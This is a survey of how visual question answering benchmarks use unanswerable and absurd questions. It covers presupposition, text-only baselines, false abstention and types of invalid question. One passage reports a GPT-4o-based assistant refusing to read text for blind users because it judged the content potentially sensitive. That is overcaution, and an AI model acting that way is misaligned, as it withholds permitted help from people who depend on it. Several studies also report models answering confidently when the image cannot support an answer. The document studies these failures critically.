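# Unanswerable and absurd questions as a test of visual question answering systems

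## Why tests of machine vision include questions that cannot be answered

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a natural-language question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?", and returns an answer, usually a word or two. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out this open-ended form of the task and released what became its most popular early dataset. The dataset contains about 205,000 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, with three questions per photograph and ten human answers per question.

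If *n* of those ten people gave the same answer as the system, the system earns min(*n*/3, 1) for the question, so one match earns a third of the credit and three or more earn full credit. Exact matching is crude ("white" and "off-white" count as different answers) but workable, because 89% of the answers in the dataset are single words. People score 83.30% by this measure.

Some tests mix valid questions, which have a determinate answer that the image supports, with invalid questions, which have no such answer. A system should abstain from answering an invalid question. It can do this by rejecting the premise, saying that the image does not show the answer, or choosing an "unanswerable" option if there is one. Hedging is not enough. Under the grading rules of *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with physics questions about videos, a doubtful reply that still commits to an answer counts as an answer,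 while "neither" in reply to a two-way choice counts as abstention.

### What a question takes for granted

Many invalid questions are invalid because of a presupposition, which is information that a speaker marks as taken for granted without asserting it. For example, "What colour is the horse?" takes for granted that there is a horse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), definite descriptions such as "the horse" presuppose that the thing described exists, and the presupposition normally remains when a speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "The horse is brown", "The horse isn't brown" and "Is the horse brown?" all carry the same assumption.

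The assumption fails when the picture has no horse, and philosophers have long disagreed about what follows. Bertrand Russell held that a sentence like "The King of France is bald" is false when there is no such king, while P. F. Strawson held that it can lack a truth value. The dispute makes no difference to a VQA test, because on either account no colour word makes "The horse is ..." true, so every answer that the question invites is wrong. "Is there a horse?" is still a valid question, because it does not presuppose a horse, and "no" is a correct answer.

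Davis (2020), in *Unanswerable Questions About Images and Texts*, repeats an example from a review by Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, who reported that VQA algorithms asked the color of a horse can answer "brown" with very high confidence when the image contains no horse. This is default answering, which means giving a plausible answer whether or not the image supports one. Davis lists thirteen categories of unanswerable visual question. Several involve no false premise but concern real things that cannot be determined from the photograph, such as whether a woman whose feet are out of sight is barefoot.

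### Question writers who can see the picture

Default answering went largely unnoticed in the early datasets because of how people wrote the questions. Agrawal and colleagues showed crowd workers a photograph and told them to stump a "smart robot" with a question that any human could easily answer from the scene. That instruction practically rules out invalid questions. It also skews the valid ones toward the answer "yes", because people ask about what they see. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, reported that 79% of the questions beginning "Is there a" in the COCO part of the dataset had the answer "yes". Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, reported that a program would score 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a" if it always answered "yes" without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image.

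The skew extends well beyond yes/no questions. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A model can learn such regularities from the training questions alone, and the way to find out how far they carry it is a text-only baseline, a model that receives the question without the image. Agrawal and colleagues ran one in 2015, along with some even cruder comparisons, on open-ended questions about photographs:

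| What the answer draws on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always "yes") | 29.66% |
| Image only | 28.13% |
| Question only | 50.39% |
| Question and image | 57.75% |

Seeing the picture added about seven points. People who had to answer without the picture scored 40.81%, well below the text-only model, presumably because they had common sense but had not learned how often each answer appeared in the dataset.

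Goyal and colleagues tried to correct the skew by collecting pairs of photographs. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked for one on which the same question had a different answer. A system that ignores the image must then get at least one of the pair wrong. Models trained on the old data scored lower on the new data. The text-only baseline fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and the strongest system they tested fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. But the workers also had to choose a photograph for which any premise in the question still held. "What is the woman doing?" could be paired only with another picture of a woman. For 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable photograph, sometimes because none of the 24 satisfied the premise. Pairing the questions with those photographs would have produced invalid questions, but the procedure did not use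 them that way. Balancing the answers therefore made it harder for a system to succeed while ignoring the image, but did not penalize a system that never abstained.

As Davis points out, a system trained only on answerable questions will always output an answer, because that was the proper response in every training example. The design of the early models guaranteed this. The best system of Agrawal and colleagues picked the highest-scoring entry from a list of the 1,000 most frequent training answers, whatever the input. *Question Relevance in VQA* (Ray, Christie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a VQA system that replied "fire hydrant" to the question "What is the capital of Argentina?"

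These figures describe datasets and models from 2015 to 2017. Today's vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can write any reply, including a refusal. But benchmarks still include questions that models can answer without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the text of 23,250 items from 18 widely used benchmarks, without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Yuan and colleagues discarded 40.7% of the items as too easy to answer without the images.

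The new numbers measure something slightly different from the old 50%. The 2015 baseline had trained on the dataset's own questions and learned which answers were common there, whereas Yuan and colleagues attribute the recent scores to clues in the wording and general knowledge the models already had. The fault is not inevitable. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which used a procedure that started from the image to produce its questions, accuracy on the plainest questions dropped by 34 to 61 percentage points when the image was removed.

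### Questions from people who cannot see the picture

The practical case for including unanswerable questions comes from blind users, who cannot check their own photographs. VizWiz, a phone application released in May 2011, let blind people take a picture, record a spoken question about it and get an answer from a human helper. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to share them anonymously. Crowd workers transcribed the recordings to keep the askers' voices out of the data. Reviewers then removed recordings with no usable question and pictures that might compromise someone's privacy, such as those showing faces, prescriptions or addressed mail, which left 31,173 questions.

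Ten new crowd workers answered each question. They could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to use, for instance all black or badly blurred, or "unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the image. At least half of the ten gave one of these two replies for 28.63% of the questions, though the share depends on the counting rule, and a breakdown by answer type in the same work puts it at 34.6%. The causes were everyday problems like poor focus, bad light, a finger over the lens, or a package turned so that the expiry date faced away. The questions themselves were sensible. One was "What type of pills are these?", and a plausible guess in reply could do real harm.

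Gurari and colleagues tested three leading models trained on standard VQA data, the balanced dataset of Goyal and colleagues, and these scored between 6% and 7% on the unanswerable questions. After training on VizWiz, the same designs scored around 80%. However, their accuracy stayed below 30% on the largest group of ordinary questions, those with neither a yes/no nor a number for an answer. Accuracy figures do not separate wrong answers from needless refusals, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from judging the picture and how much from replying "unanswerable" more readily.

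Gurari and colleagues also set a separate task of predicting, from an image and a question, whether the question is unanswerable. They scored it by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the unanswerable questions above the answerable ones. A random ranking would score roughly the share of unanswerable questions in the data. The only publicly available method at the time, which compared the question with an automatically generated caption, scored 30.6, hardly better than chance. It had been trained on clear photographs paired with questions that did not fit them, not on photographs with blur or stray fingers. A model that Gurari and colleagues trained on VizWiz, using both the question and the image, scored 71.7.

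A version given only the image, however, reached 64. Much of what makes a VizWiz question unanswerable is visible in the photograph alone, so a system that only detected bad photographs would score respectably. The dataset is excellent evidence that invalid questions arise in real use, but a high score on it is weaker evidence that a system has compared the question with the picture.

Problems also arise for reasons other than bad photographs. In one example from *VIABench* (2026), a benchmark of videos from blind people, open models described an escalator malfunction to a user who was standing on a fixed staircase. Sighted people who really want to know something may behave similarly to blind users. Davis found no dataset of sighted people's questions collected in a comparably natural setting, but expected that almost all of them would be questions the asker could not easily answer by looking,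 such as what the people in a picnic photograph had for lunch.

### Declining invalid questions and still answering valid ones

A test with invalid questions has to check both that a system declines them and that it still answers the valid ones, because a system that always declines would pass the first check and one that always answers would at least attempt every valid question. Declining a question that the image does settle is called false abstention. Tests of reading comprehension have the same difficulty. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to the text dataset SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0, on which a program that always abstained scored 48.9 out of 100 and the best model tested scored 66.3.

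A single score for valid and invalid questions can hide which mistake a system makes. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, reported separate results for eight current open models on a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid questions. The models answered 100% of the valid questions but abstained on only 11.4% of the invalid ones. Their combined score was 55.7%, slightly above the 50% a system would get by always answering.

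How much false abstention matters depends partly on users. Ray and colleagues showed crowd workers two agents with the same underlying VQA model, one that answered every question and one that first checked whether the question applied to the image. The workers picked the checking agent as more intelligent, reasonable and human-like 65.8% of the time, and the other 1.6% of the time. They often preferred the checking agent even when it wrongly refused a legitimate question that the other had answered incorrectly. However, about four-fifths of the questions in the study were irrelevant to the picture, which favours the agent that declines. People who need the answer may also be less forgiving of wrong refusals than these workers, who could see the picture for themselves.

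Both mistakes occur in everyday use. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study of 20 blind and low-vision people using an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of 549 questions the researchers judged answerable, the application got 22.2% wrong or partly wrong and declined to answer 10.8%. Nearly half of the refusals came when users asked it to read text, mostly because the model treated the content as potentially sensitive, a reason unrelated to what the photograph shows. When the text was unreadable, the application gave confident-sounding answers instead of abstaining.

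## An early set of absurd questions that a model could pass without seeing the image

In VizWiz, a model could often detect an unanswerable question from the photograph alone, but in an earlier and much larger set of invalid questions, the wording was enough. Kafle and Kanan presented this set at a computer vision conference in October 2017, as part of their Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC) dataset. They called the questions "absurd" because each asks about an object absent from the photograph, so the only correct reply is "does not apply". A model without access to the photographs gave that reply to almost 97% of them.

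TDIUC contains 1,654,167 questions about 167,437 photographs, in 12 types:

| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Object presence | Is there a cat in the image? | 657,134 |
| Absurd | What color is the horse? (no horse in the image) | 366,654 |
| Colour | What color is the man's tie? | 195,564 |
| Counting | How many horses are there? | 164,762 |
| Kind of object | What kind of furniture is in the picture? | 93,555 |
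| Scene | What room is this? | 66,706 |
| Position | What is to the left of the man on the sofa? | 38,326 |
| Sport | What are they playing? | 31,644 |
| Other attributes | What shape is the clock? | 28,676 |
| Activity | What is the girl doing? | 8,530 |
| Sentiment | How is she feeling? | 2,095 |
| Use of objects | What object can be used to break glass? | 521 |

### How the absurd questions were made

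Volunteers wrote only 937 of the questions. About 360,000 came from two existing collections, the VQA dataset and Visual Genome, and a program generated the other 1.29 million. Most of the generated questions relied on annotations in COCO, which name and outline the objects in each photograph. If the annotations mark three horses, a program can use a template to produce the question "How many horses are there?" and its answer, "three".

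The same annotations made absurd questions easy to produce. For each COCO photograph, Kafle and Kanan listed the objects absent from it. They then searched the rest of TDIUC for questions about those objects, left out yes/no and counting questions, and drew three of the rest at random. Doing this for 122,218 photographs produced 366,654 absurd questions, or 22% of the dataset.

Yes/no and counting questions had to be removed because they usually stay valid when the object is missing, with "no" or "zero" as the correct answer.

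An advantage of this method is that every absurd question is copied from a genuine one, so nothing in its grammar or vocabulary marks it as odd. "What color is the horse?" is a valid question unless the photograph has no horse in it, so in principle a model has to see the photograph to tell whether the question is absurd.

But Kafle and Kanan did not control how often each question was absurd and how often it was genuine. Most objects are absent from most photographs, so a question about a giraffe can be absurd for almost any photograph but genuine only for those that show a giraffe. If a question appears with 10 photographs that contain the object and 90 that do not, a model that always answers "does not apply" will be right 90 times out of 100, including every time the question is absurd. Kafle and Kanan kept the test photographs separate from the training photographs, but this does not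 prevent the problem, because the same questions appear in both sets.

They took more care with the object presence questions. Exactly half have the answer "yes" and half "no", and for the "no" questions the program was more likely to choose absent objects related to something in the picture, such as a truck in a street full of cars. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, trained on the older datasets, got 86.3% of the "yes" questions right but only 11.2% of the "no" questions. After training on TDIUC, it got 95.02% and 92.26% right. So a model of that period could learn to detect that an object was missing when the training data required it.

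Even for object presence questions, which were split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, the wording helped a model guess the answer. A text-only baseline scored 69.06%, well above the 50% it would get by always answering "yes". Presumably some objects appeared more often in "yes" questions and others in "no" questions.

### High scores from the question alone

Kafle and Kanan trained several models on TDIUC, all of which treated "does not apply" as one more possible answer. Four are most relevant here. QUES, the text-only baseline, is a simple linear classifier that uses a numerical summary of the question. Q+I is the same kind of classifier with a summary of the image added. MCB, short for multimodal compact bilinear pooling, combines the two summaries so that every element of one interacts with every element of the other. MCB-A, the challenge winner, adds spatial attention, which gives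 more weight to the parts of the image relevant to the question.

On the absurd questions, the two simple classifiers beat the two sophisticated models by more than ten points. Kafle and Kanan then scored all four on the genuine questions worded identically to absurd ones. These are valid twins, meaning each differs from a matching invalid question in only one way, here the image. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the unweighted mean of the two figures beside it.

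| Model | Absurd questions | Same questions when genuine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUES | 96.71% | 6.77% | 51.7% |
| Q+I | 96.98% | 34% | 65.5% |
| MCB | 83.44% | 62.44% | 72.9% |
| MCB-A | 84.82% | 68.83% | 76.8% |

The ranking on absurd questions nearly reverses on the average, with Q+I and QUES falling from the top to the bottom and MCB-A and MCB rising from the bottom to the top. A program that always replied "does not apply" would score 100% on absurd questions and 0% on the rest, for an average of 50%, and QUES does barely better than that. Adding attention to MCB improved both its score on absurd questions and its average, as we would expect if attention helped the model find the object or notice that it was missing.

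As with the VizWiz scores, the accuracy on genuine questions does not separate wrong answers from needless refusals. QUES could only guess at colours, so it would have done poorly on these questions even if it had never refused one.

*Question Type Guided Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Shi, Furlanello and colleagues, 2018) gives more direct evidence that the wording was a cue. Part of its model was trained to predict which of the 12 types a question belonged to from the text alone, and it labelled 95.46% of the absurd questions as absurd. Each of those questions also exists in a genuine version, so this result was only possible if most of the wordings appeared mainly as absurd questions.

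It made its mistakes on genuine questions, labelling 67.43% of the activity questions and 26.01% of the sport questions as absurd. Activity questions were probably the worst affected because the whole dataset has only 8,530 of them, so absurd copies could easily outnumber the originals.

Shi and colleagues also found that more than 60% of the absurd questions began with "What color". That is at least 220,000 questions, more than all the genuine colour questions in TDIUC. Yet the component recognized 86.10% of the genuine colour questions, so it must have used more than the opening words. Perhaps the genuine ones were often more specific, like the one about the man's tie.

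### Training again without the absurd questions

Kafle and Kanan removed the absurd questions from the training data for Q+I and MCB to test whether the models did badly on genuine questions because they had learned to decline them. If so, the models should improve, but if they could not read the image well enough, the change should make little difference.

| Question type | Q+I, with absurd | Q+I, without | MCB, with absurd | MCB, without |
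|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 24.16% | 48.55% | 51.42% | 53.58% |
| Other attributes | 42.89% | 51.47% | 53.24% | 54.62% |
| Colour | 43.69% | 50.52% | 56.93% | 57.07% |
| Object presence | 69.43% | 69.50% | 91.84% | 91.55% |
| Counting | 44.82% | 44.84% | 50.29% | 50.07% |

When trained without absurd questions, Q+I doubled its accuracy on activity questions with the same architecture and the same information about the image. It had been able to answer many of these questions all along, but training on absurd questions had taught it not to. Object presence and counting questions serve as a natural control because Kafle and Kanan never drew absurd questions from either type, and Q+I's accuracy on both hardly changed.

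MCB's mean accuracy over the 11 other types changed much less. Calculated from the scores for each type, it was 64.1% with absurd questions in training and 64.0% without them. (The study reports 66.07% for the second figure, which does not match the scores in its own column.) Kafle and Kanan concluded that MCB was better than Q+I at identifying absurd questions, even though it scored 13 points lower on them. The results on the valid twins and after retraining both support that conclusion.

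### Averages over question types

The absurd questions were only part of the study, which mainly aimed to stop large, easy groups of questions from dominating a model's overall score. Kafle and Kanan noted that in the original VQA data, a 15% improvement on questions beginning "Is" or "Are" would raise overall accuracy by more than five points, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would add only 4.1 points. TDIUC is also uneven, with object presence and absurd questions making up 62% of the total.

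To correct for this, they calculated accuracy separately for each type and then combined the 12 results. The arithmetic mean-per-type accuracy is the sum of the 12 accuracies divided by 12, so the 521 questions about the use of objects count as much as the 657,134 about object presence. The harmonic mean-per-type accuracy is 12 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the accuracies. Low accuracies pull it down more than they do the arithmetic mean. For two types with accuracies of 90% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 50% and the harmonic mean is 18%.

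How accuracy is averaged can change which model looks better. A plain four-layer neural network scored 81.07% when every question counted equally, ahead of MCB's 79.20%. MCB led on both averages across question types, with an arithmetic mean of 65.75% to the network's 60.87% and a harmonic mean of 58.03% to the network's 42.80%. The network did well on the two largest types and poorly on several small ones.

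Kafle and Kanan also proposed normalized versions, which correct for common answers within a type. These calculate accuracy separately for each correct answer and average the results, so a model gains little by replying "two" to every counting question. Normalization lowered MCB-A's score for recognizing kinds of object from 85.54% to 23.22%.

None of this corrects the absurd score. Absurd questions have only one correct answer, so there is nothing to average over, and QUES keeps its 96.71% in the normalized results. Averaging over types does give a low score to a model that declines every question, because it would score zero on the other 11 types. But a model that declines too often loses less than it should. Its errors on the valid versions of absurd questions are spread over several types, where they are mixed with errors on questions that never had an absurd version, while its score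 on absurd questions makes up a full twelfth of the average.

When Q+I was trained with absurd questions, its mean over the 11 ordinary types was 51.45%, and its absurd score raised its overall mean to 55.25%. When it was trained without them, its mean over the 11 types was 57.03%. Leaving absurd questions out of training therefore improved its score on the ordinary questions by 5.6 points, but comparing the two overall means makes the improvement look like 1.8. Reporting each absurd score next to the score on its valid twins, as Kafle and Kanan did in their discussion, avoids this problem. The two scores can also be combined, most simply with a plain average.

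### Later scores on the same questions

Later work on TDIUC often reported the score on absurd questions but left out the score on the same questions when asked about images they fit. Mishra, Anand and Guha (2023), in *VQA with Cascade of Self- and Co-Attention Blocks*, reported 97.28% on absurd questions for a new model and listed earlier results from 84.82% to 100%, without that comparison. Their model also beat the older ones on colour and activity questions, so it was clearly not declining every question, but the absurd score is little evidence of this.

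The 100% in their comparison comes from a model by Shi and colleagues that received the correct type of each question as an input, even during testing. For an absurd question the type is "absurd", so the input effectively contained the answer. When the model had to predict the type itself, it scored 98.57%, but its accuracy on activity questions was 53.13%, which rose to 58.61% when Shi and colleagues left out absurd questions.

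These results no longer show what machines can do. The models were trained on TDIUC's own questions and picked answers from a fixed list. A current vision-language model that had not trained on those questions would have no reason to associate a particular one with "does not apply". However, any test whose invalid questions are recognizable from their text can still reward a system for ignoring the image, and this problem continues in newer benchmarks. He and Chen could predict which questions in one later benchmark were valid from their text with 90% accuracy, and *MMOOC* (2026), a benchmark of invalid questions, reports that some of its own seem to contain such cues.

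TDIUC also covered only a narrow range of invalid questions. In *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, the review from which Davis took the brown horse example, Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019) acknowledged that the absurd questions tested only whether a model could detect if an object was in the picture, and that more complex forms of absurdity had yet to be tested.

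## Kinds of invalid question and the reply each one calls for

A question can be invalid for reasons other than an absent object, and the right reply depends on the reason. If a photograph shows an empty field, a good reply to "What colour is the horse?" is "There is no horse in the picture." If it shows a horse at dusk as a black outline, the reply should be "The image does not show it", because the horse has a colour that a better photograph would reveal. If the horse is plainly brown but the only options are black, white and grey, the reply should be "None of these", because only the options are at fault.

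These replies are about different things (the scene, the evidence and the list of options), and they lead the asker to do different things next. Someone told that the picture is too dark takes another photograph instead of dropping the question, as they would if told there is no horse. If a test labels all these cases "unanswerable" and checks only for abstention, a system can get full marks while giving the wrong reason, such as telling the owner of the brown horse that the picture is too dark.

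Using a single label for all invalid questions also obscures large differences in performance. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, had people write 1,636 questions that a household robot should decline after seeing a video of its surroundings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models they tested, declined 42.8% of the questions overall, while people declined 91.2%. The model declined 86.3% of the questions about information missing from the video, 39.7% of those with a false premise and 4.4% of those that could refer to several things.

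A practical way to sort invalid questions is by what would have to change to make them answerable, such as the scene, the photograph, the wording or the options.

### Non-visual questions and false premises

Ray and colleagues separated non-visual questions, which need no image, from visual questions with a false premise, such as "What is the girl wearing?" about a picture without a girl. They built a detector for each kind.

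The dataset for the non-visual detector combined 121,512 questions from the VQA dataset with 9,952 general-knowledge and philosophical questions from the internet. The detector did not need the image, because a question like "Do dogs fly?" is non-visual whatever the picture shows. It received only the part of speech of each word, so "What is the man doing?" became pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, verb. It reached 92% accuracy, averaged over the two classes so that always picking the larger one would score 50%. Hand-written rules, such as treating a bare plural noun followed by a verb ("Do dogs fly?") as a sign of a non-visual question, reached 76%.

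False premises were harder to detect. Ray and colleagues paired images with random questions and asked three workers whether each question applied to its image. By majority vote, 79% of the 10,793 pairs had a false premise, though all three workers agreed only 78% of the time. The best detector, which generated its own question about the image and measured how closely it resembled the one asked, was 74% to 75% accurate. Detectors based on the uncertainty of a VQA model's answer reached at most 64%.

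The right reply to a non-visual question is less obvious. Davis suggests the proper answer to a completely irrelevant question is "What are you talking about?", while Ray and colleagues would also accept a correct answer from another source of knowledge. Their view suits current models better. Someone who asks for the capital of Argentina presumably wants to hear "Buenos Aires", and there is no reason for a model that can answer correctly to withhold the answer. The question still counts as invalid here because the image supports no answer, but a test should not treat the right answer as a failure to abstain.

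*The Promise of Premise* (Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues, 2017) defines a premise as a fact about the image that the question implies, and calls a question irrelevant if at least one of its premises is false. "What brand of racket is the man holding?" has three premises: there is a man, there is a racket, and the man is holding it. The paper calls an object a first-order premise (<man>), an object with an attribute a second-order premise (<man, tall>), and a relation a third-order premise (<man, holding, racket>).

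They used this definition to build a dataset called Question Relevance Prediction and Explanation (QRPE). For each question from the VQA dataset, they searched for photographs in which exactly one premise was false and kept the one that looked most like the original. One question was about the colour of a fork, and the original photograph showed a meal with an orange fork beside it. QRPE pairs that question with a photograph of a similar meal served with chopsticks, whereas Ray and colleagues, who paired at random, had matched it with one of a man playing baseball.

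QRPE has 53,911 such pairs of photographs, each labelled with the premise that fails. In 50,035 an object is missing, and in the other 3,876 an object has the wrong attribute. Attributes are difficult because an object can have many at once. A red dog may also be old, so Mahendru and colleagues accepted only opposites ("young" for "old") and alternatives of the same type ("green" for "red"). They left out relations, partly because verbs rarely exclude one another as clearly. When they checked 1,000 examples by hand, the premise was false in 97.3% of the mismatched photographs.

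The best detector was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 56.0% of the time when the false premise was an attribute. A separate model that judged whether a particular premise was false reached 61.1% accuracy. Although the accuracy was low, the aim was sensible, because a reply such as "The ground is not wet" corrects the asker's mistake, unlike a bare refusal.

Some attributes, such as size, have no sharp boundary. In *Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering*, Prabhakar, Kulkarni and Zhang (2018) extended QRPE to 3.7 million pairs and found that it could be unclear whether a container was large or small, and so whether "What is in the small container?" had a false premise. They therefore concentrated on missing objects.

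### Category mistakes and insufficient evidence

Davis gives "What did the rug eat for lunch?" as an example of a question that is meaningless in any context. Philosophers call this a category mistake, because it attributes to a thing a property that such a thing cannot have. No photograph could make the question valid, whereas "What colour is the horse?" is valid if the photograph shows a horse. "Rugs don't eat" is a better reply than "I can't tell", which implies that the rug ate something.

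"I can't tell" is the right reply when the evidence is insufficient: an answer exists, but the image does not settle it. Davis uses a photograph of a picnic to distinguish several causes. Some details are too small to make out (is the woman wearing lipstick?), some are hidden (is there lemonade in the covered jug?) and some are outside the frame (what is casting that shadow?). The viewpoint can also leave it unclear which of two women is taller. Other facts, such as whether a woman has perfect pitch, are ones that hardly any photograph could show.

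Davis would say "I don't think it's possible to tell" when nobody could answer from the photograph, and "I can't judge" when somebody else might. An expert, for example, might identify a tree from its trunk. So whether the photograph gives enough evidence depends partly on what the viewer knows. Such questions are risky in a test because the model may know more about trees than the people who wrote the answers.

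The cause also determines what the asker should do next. A visitor can move closer to a room number that is too far away to read, or move a door that hides it. In *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark about what is visible in photographs, a model must give a reason code along with its judgement. When several causes apply, *VB* uses a fixed order of priority to choose one code, with obstruction first. A grader of free-form replies could instead accept any cause that applies. *VB* also distinguishes what is visible from what is present. If the room number can't be seen in a photograph, "Is the room number visible?" is still a valid question with the answer "no", but "What is the room number?" is invalid.

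Other benchmarks record why a question is invalid. He and Chen attach an explanation of the missing evidence to each unanswerable question. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) requires a different reply for each category. The model has to name the problem if blur or an obstruction hides a detail, and say that it cannot verify the answer if the question is about a relationship or an intention that no picture could confirm.

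### Several good answers, or none on the list

A question can also have no definite answer because it could refer to several things in the picture. Wu and colleagues give the example "What is on the white cabinet?", asked about a room with several white cabinets. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) distinguishes two ways of responding. If a picture shows one baseball player running and another fielding, "What is this player doing right now?" has two good answers, and giving both is quickest. If a picture shows a room full of furniture, "What shape is this furniture?" calls for a clarifying question.

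The boundary between listing and asking is subjective. For each of 200 questions, Jang and Kim asked three people how they would respond. The results supported the intended strategy for 98 of the 100 questions that were clear or easy to resolve from context, but for only 64 of the 100 that called for listing or asking. People often differed when there were three or four candidates, so a test should accept either response in those cases.

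Disagreement among human answers is not enough to show that a question is ambiguous. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) lists nine reasons for such disagreement, including synonyms, such as "round" and "circular", and different levels of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing". A question is still valid if its answers differ only in these two ways.

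In multiple-choice tests, the answer options can also be at fault. According to *Dr. No* (2026), the MM-UPD benchmark covers questions whose correct option is missing, questions whose options do not fit them, and questions that do not fit the image. "None of these" is a complete reply when only the correct option is missing. When the question does not fit the image, that reply is true but does not explain why no option is correct.

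Finally, the image may be missing, blank or wrong. A system that receives no usable image should say so and ask for another. It cannot always detect a wrong image, because the input may not show which image the asker meant to send. If someone sends "What colour is the horse?" with a photograph of a baseball game, the system can only reply that the photograph shows no horse. Many of the questions and images that Ray and colleagues paired at random are like this, so "false premise" and "wrong image" describe them equally well.

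### Borderline cases

Mahendru and colleagues left counting questions out of QRPE, just as Kafle and Kanan had left them out of the absurd questions, because "How many horses are there?" is still valid when the field is empty, and the answer is zero. But a counting question can still contain a false premise, as "How many horses are drinking from the trough?" does when there is no trough. "Zero" is then correct, but "There is no trough" is more helpful.

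"Is the horse brown?" is harder to answer. If there is no horse, "no" is correct on Russell's account, but the question has no true answer on Strawson's. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* recounts that Strawson noticed differences between examples. "The King of France is bald" seems impossible to evaluate, but "The King of France is behind that door" seems simply false. Kai von Fintel attributes this difference to another untruth in the second sentence besides the king's existence, presumably that somebody is behind the door. By the same reasoning, "Is the horse standing on the table?" should get a plain "no" if the table is empty. "Is the horse brown?" has no other claim to check, and a plain "no" suggests that there is a horse but it isn't brown.

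The best reply is "No, there is no horse." A grader could accept "no" by itself, but that answer is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that says "no" to everything would also give it. It is safer to leave such questions out, as Mahendru and colleagues did.

Some false premises do little harm because the asker's meaning is clear. In *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a user might call a train a bus and ask a question about it. Ma and colleagues measured how often 20 models corrected such descriptions, but did not count answering without a correction as an error. On average, the models corrected about 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes and 15% of wrong locations. The gap between identities and attributes did not persist when the researchers tried other wrong words, but the rate for locations stayed low. A model that answers without correcting the user may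 be being polite or may have missed the mistake, so a short correction before the answer is useful because it shows that the model noticed.

A question may also be only partly invalid. Kim and colleagues give the example "In front of the four elephants, what large object lies on the ground?", where the number of elephants is wrong but the object is present. The ideal reply corrects the number and names the object. GPT-5 corrected 63% of false premises that stood alone but handled only 14% of these mixed questions correctly, though the mixed questions were scored more strictly because the rest of the answer also had to be right. Their example of a false premise that stands alone, "Are there four elephants visible in the enclosure?", is better described as a valid question with the answer "no".

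The hardest decision is whether to accept a guess. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions about videos into three groups: those the video answers, those it doesn't answer but contains a clue to, and those it contains no clue to. In one video, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, and the question is what the worker will do next. The video doesn't show the next step, but "Probably lay new flooring, because the floor beside it is finished" is more useful than a refusal. Two annotators sorted 60 questions independently and agreed on 57, so people can apply the distinction consistently.

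Most benchmarks have no category for a hedged guess. According to Zhang and colleagues, MM-AQA, MoHoBench and similar tests treat abstention as yes or no. In TRAPSBench, a hedged guess fails. Zhang and colleagues count it as the only correct reply when there is a clue. Kim and colleagues accept it for unverifiable relationships and intentions if the model makes clear that it is guessing.

The hedge matters because models seldom hedge unprompted. On average, ten models reached the answer suggested by the clue for 76.8% of these questions, but presented it as a guess for only 1.1%. They also reached it 47.6% of the time without the video, so a good part of their success came from general expectations. A guess that names its clue is easier to trust because the user can check it, but it can still be a poor reply when the stakes are high, as when a blind person asks about pills and is told "Probably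 aspirin, because the bottle is white."

### Impossible pictures and fictional characters

These distinctions help in judging *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 1,500 questions that are meant to look answerable but have no answer. Its 300 images fall into three groups. Hybrids combine animals with objects, such as a horse with mechanical parts. Surreal images show impossible or dreamlike scenes, such as soup served in a shoe. The remaining images show existing fictional or mythological figures, such as Zeus and Mickey Mouse. Saadat and colleagues generated the hybrids and surreal scenes with AI tools and collected the rest from public sources. Each group has five question types, which for hybrids include diet and movement, and each image has one question of each type. A second person checked whether each question could reasonably be answered from the image.

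Saadat and colleagues gave four wrong options with every question. They instructed the model to return the number 5 if its answer resembled "The answer is unknown" or one of several similar phrases. They also ran the questions without the options. The table shows the share of questions for which each model returned 5.

| Model | Figures, options | Hybrids, options | Surreal, options | Figures, no options | Hybrids, no options | Surreal, no options |
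|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 0% | 3% | 4% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 73.8% | 48.4% | 89.2% | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 33.6% | 25.8% | 79.2% | 81.4% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 61.0% | 69.6% | 46.6% |

Saadat and colleagues concluded that models recognize unanswerable questions more readily without options to choose from, but the wording of the prompt could also explain the result. Even without options, they told the model to write just the option number, and 5 was the only number they offered. LLaVA also returned 5 for 97.2% of 1,000 ordinary questions from the VQA dataset, so its high scores do not show that it recognized unanswerable questions. Gemini returned 5 for about 15% of the ordinary questions, so it did distinguish between the two sets.

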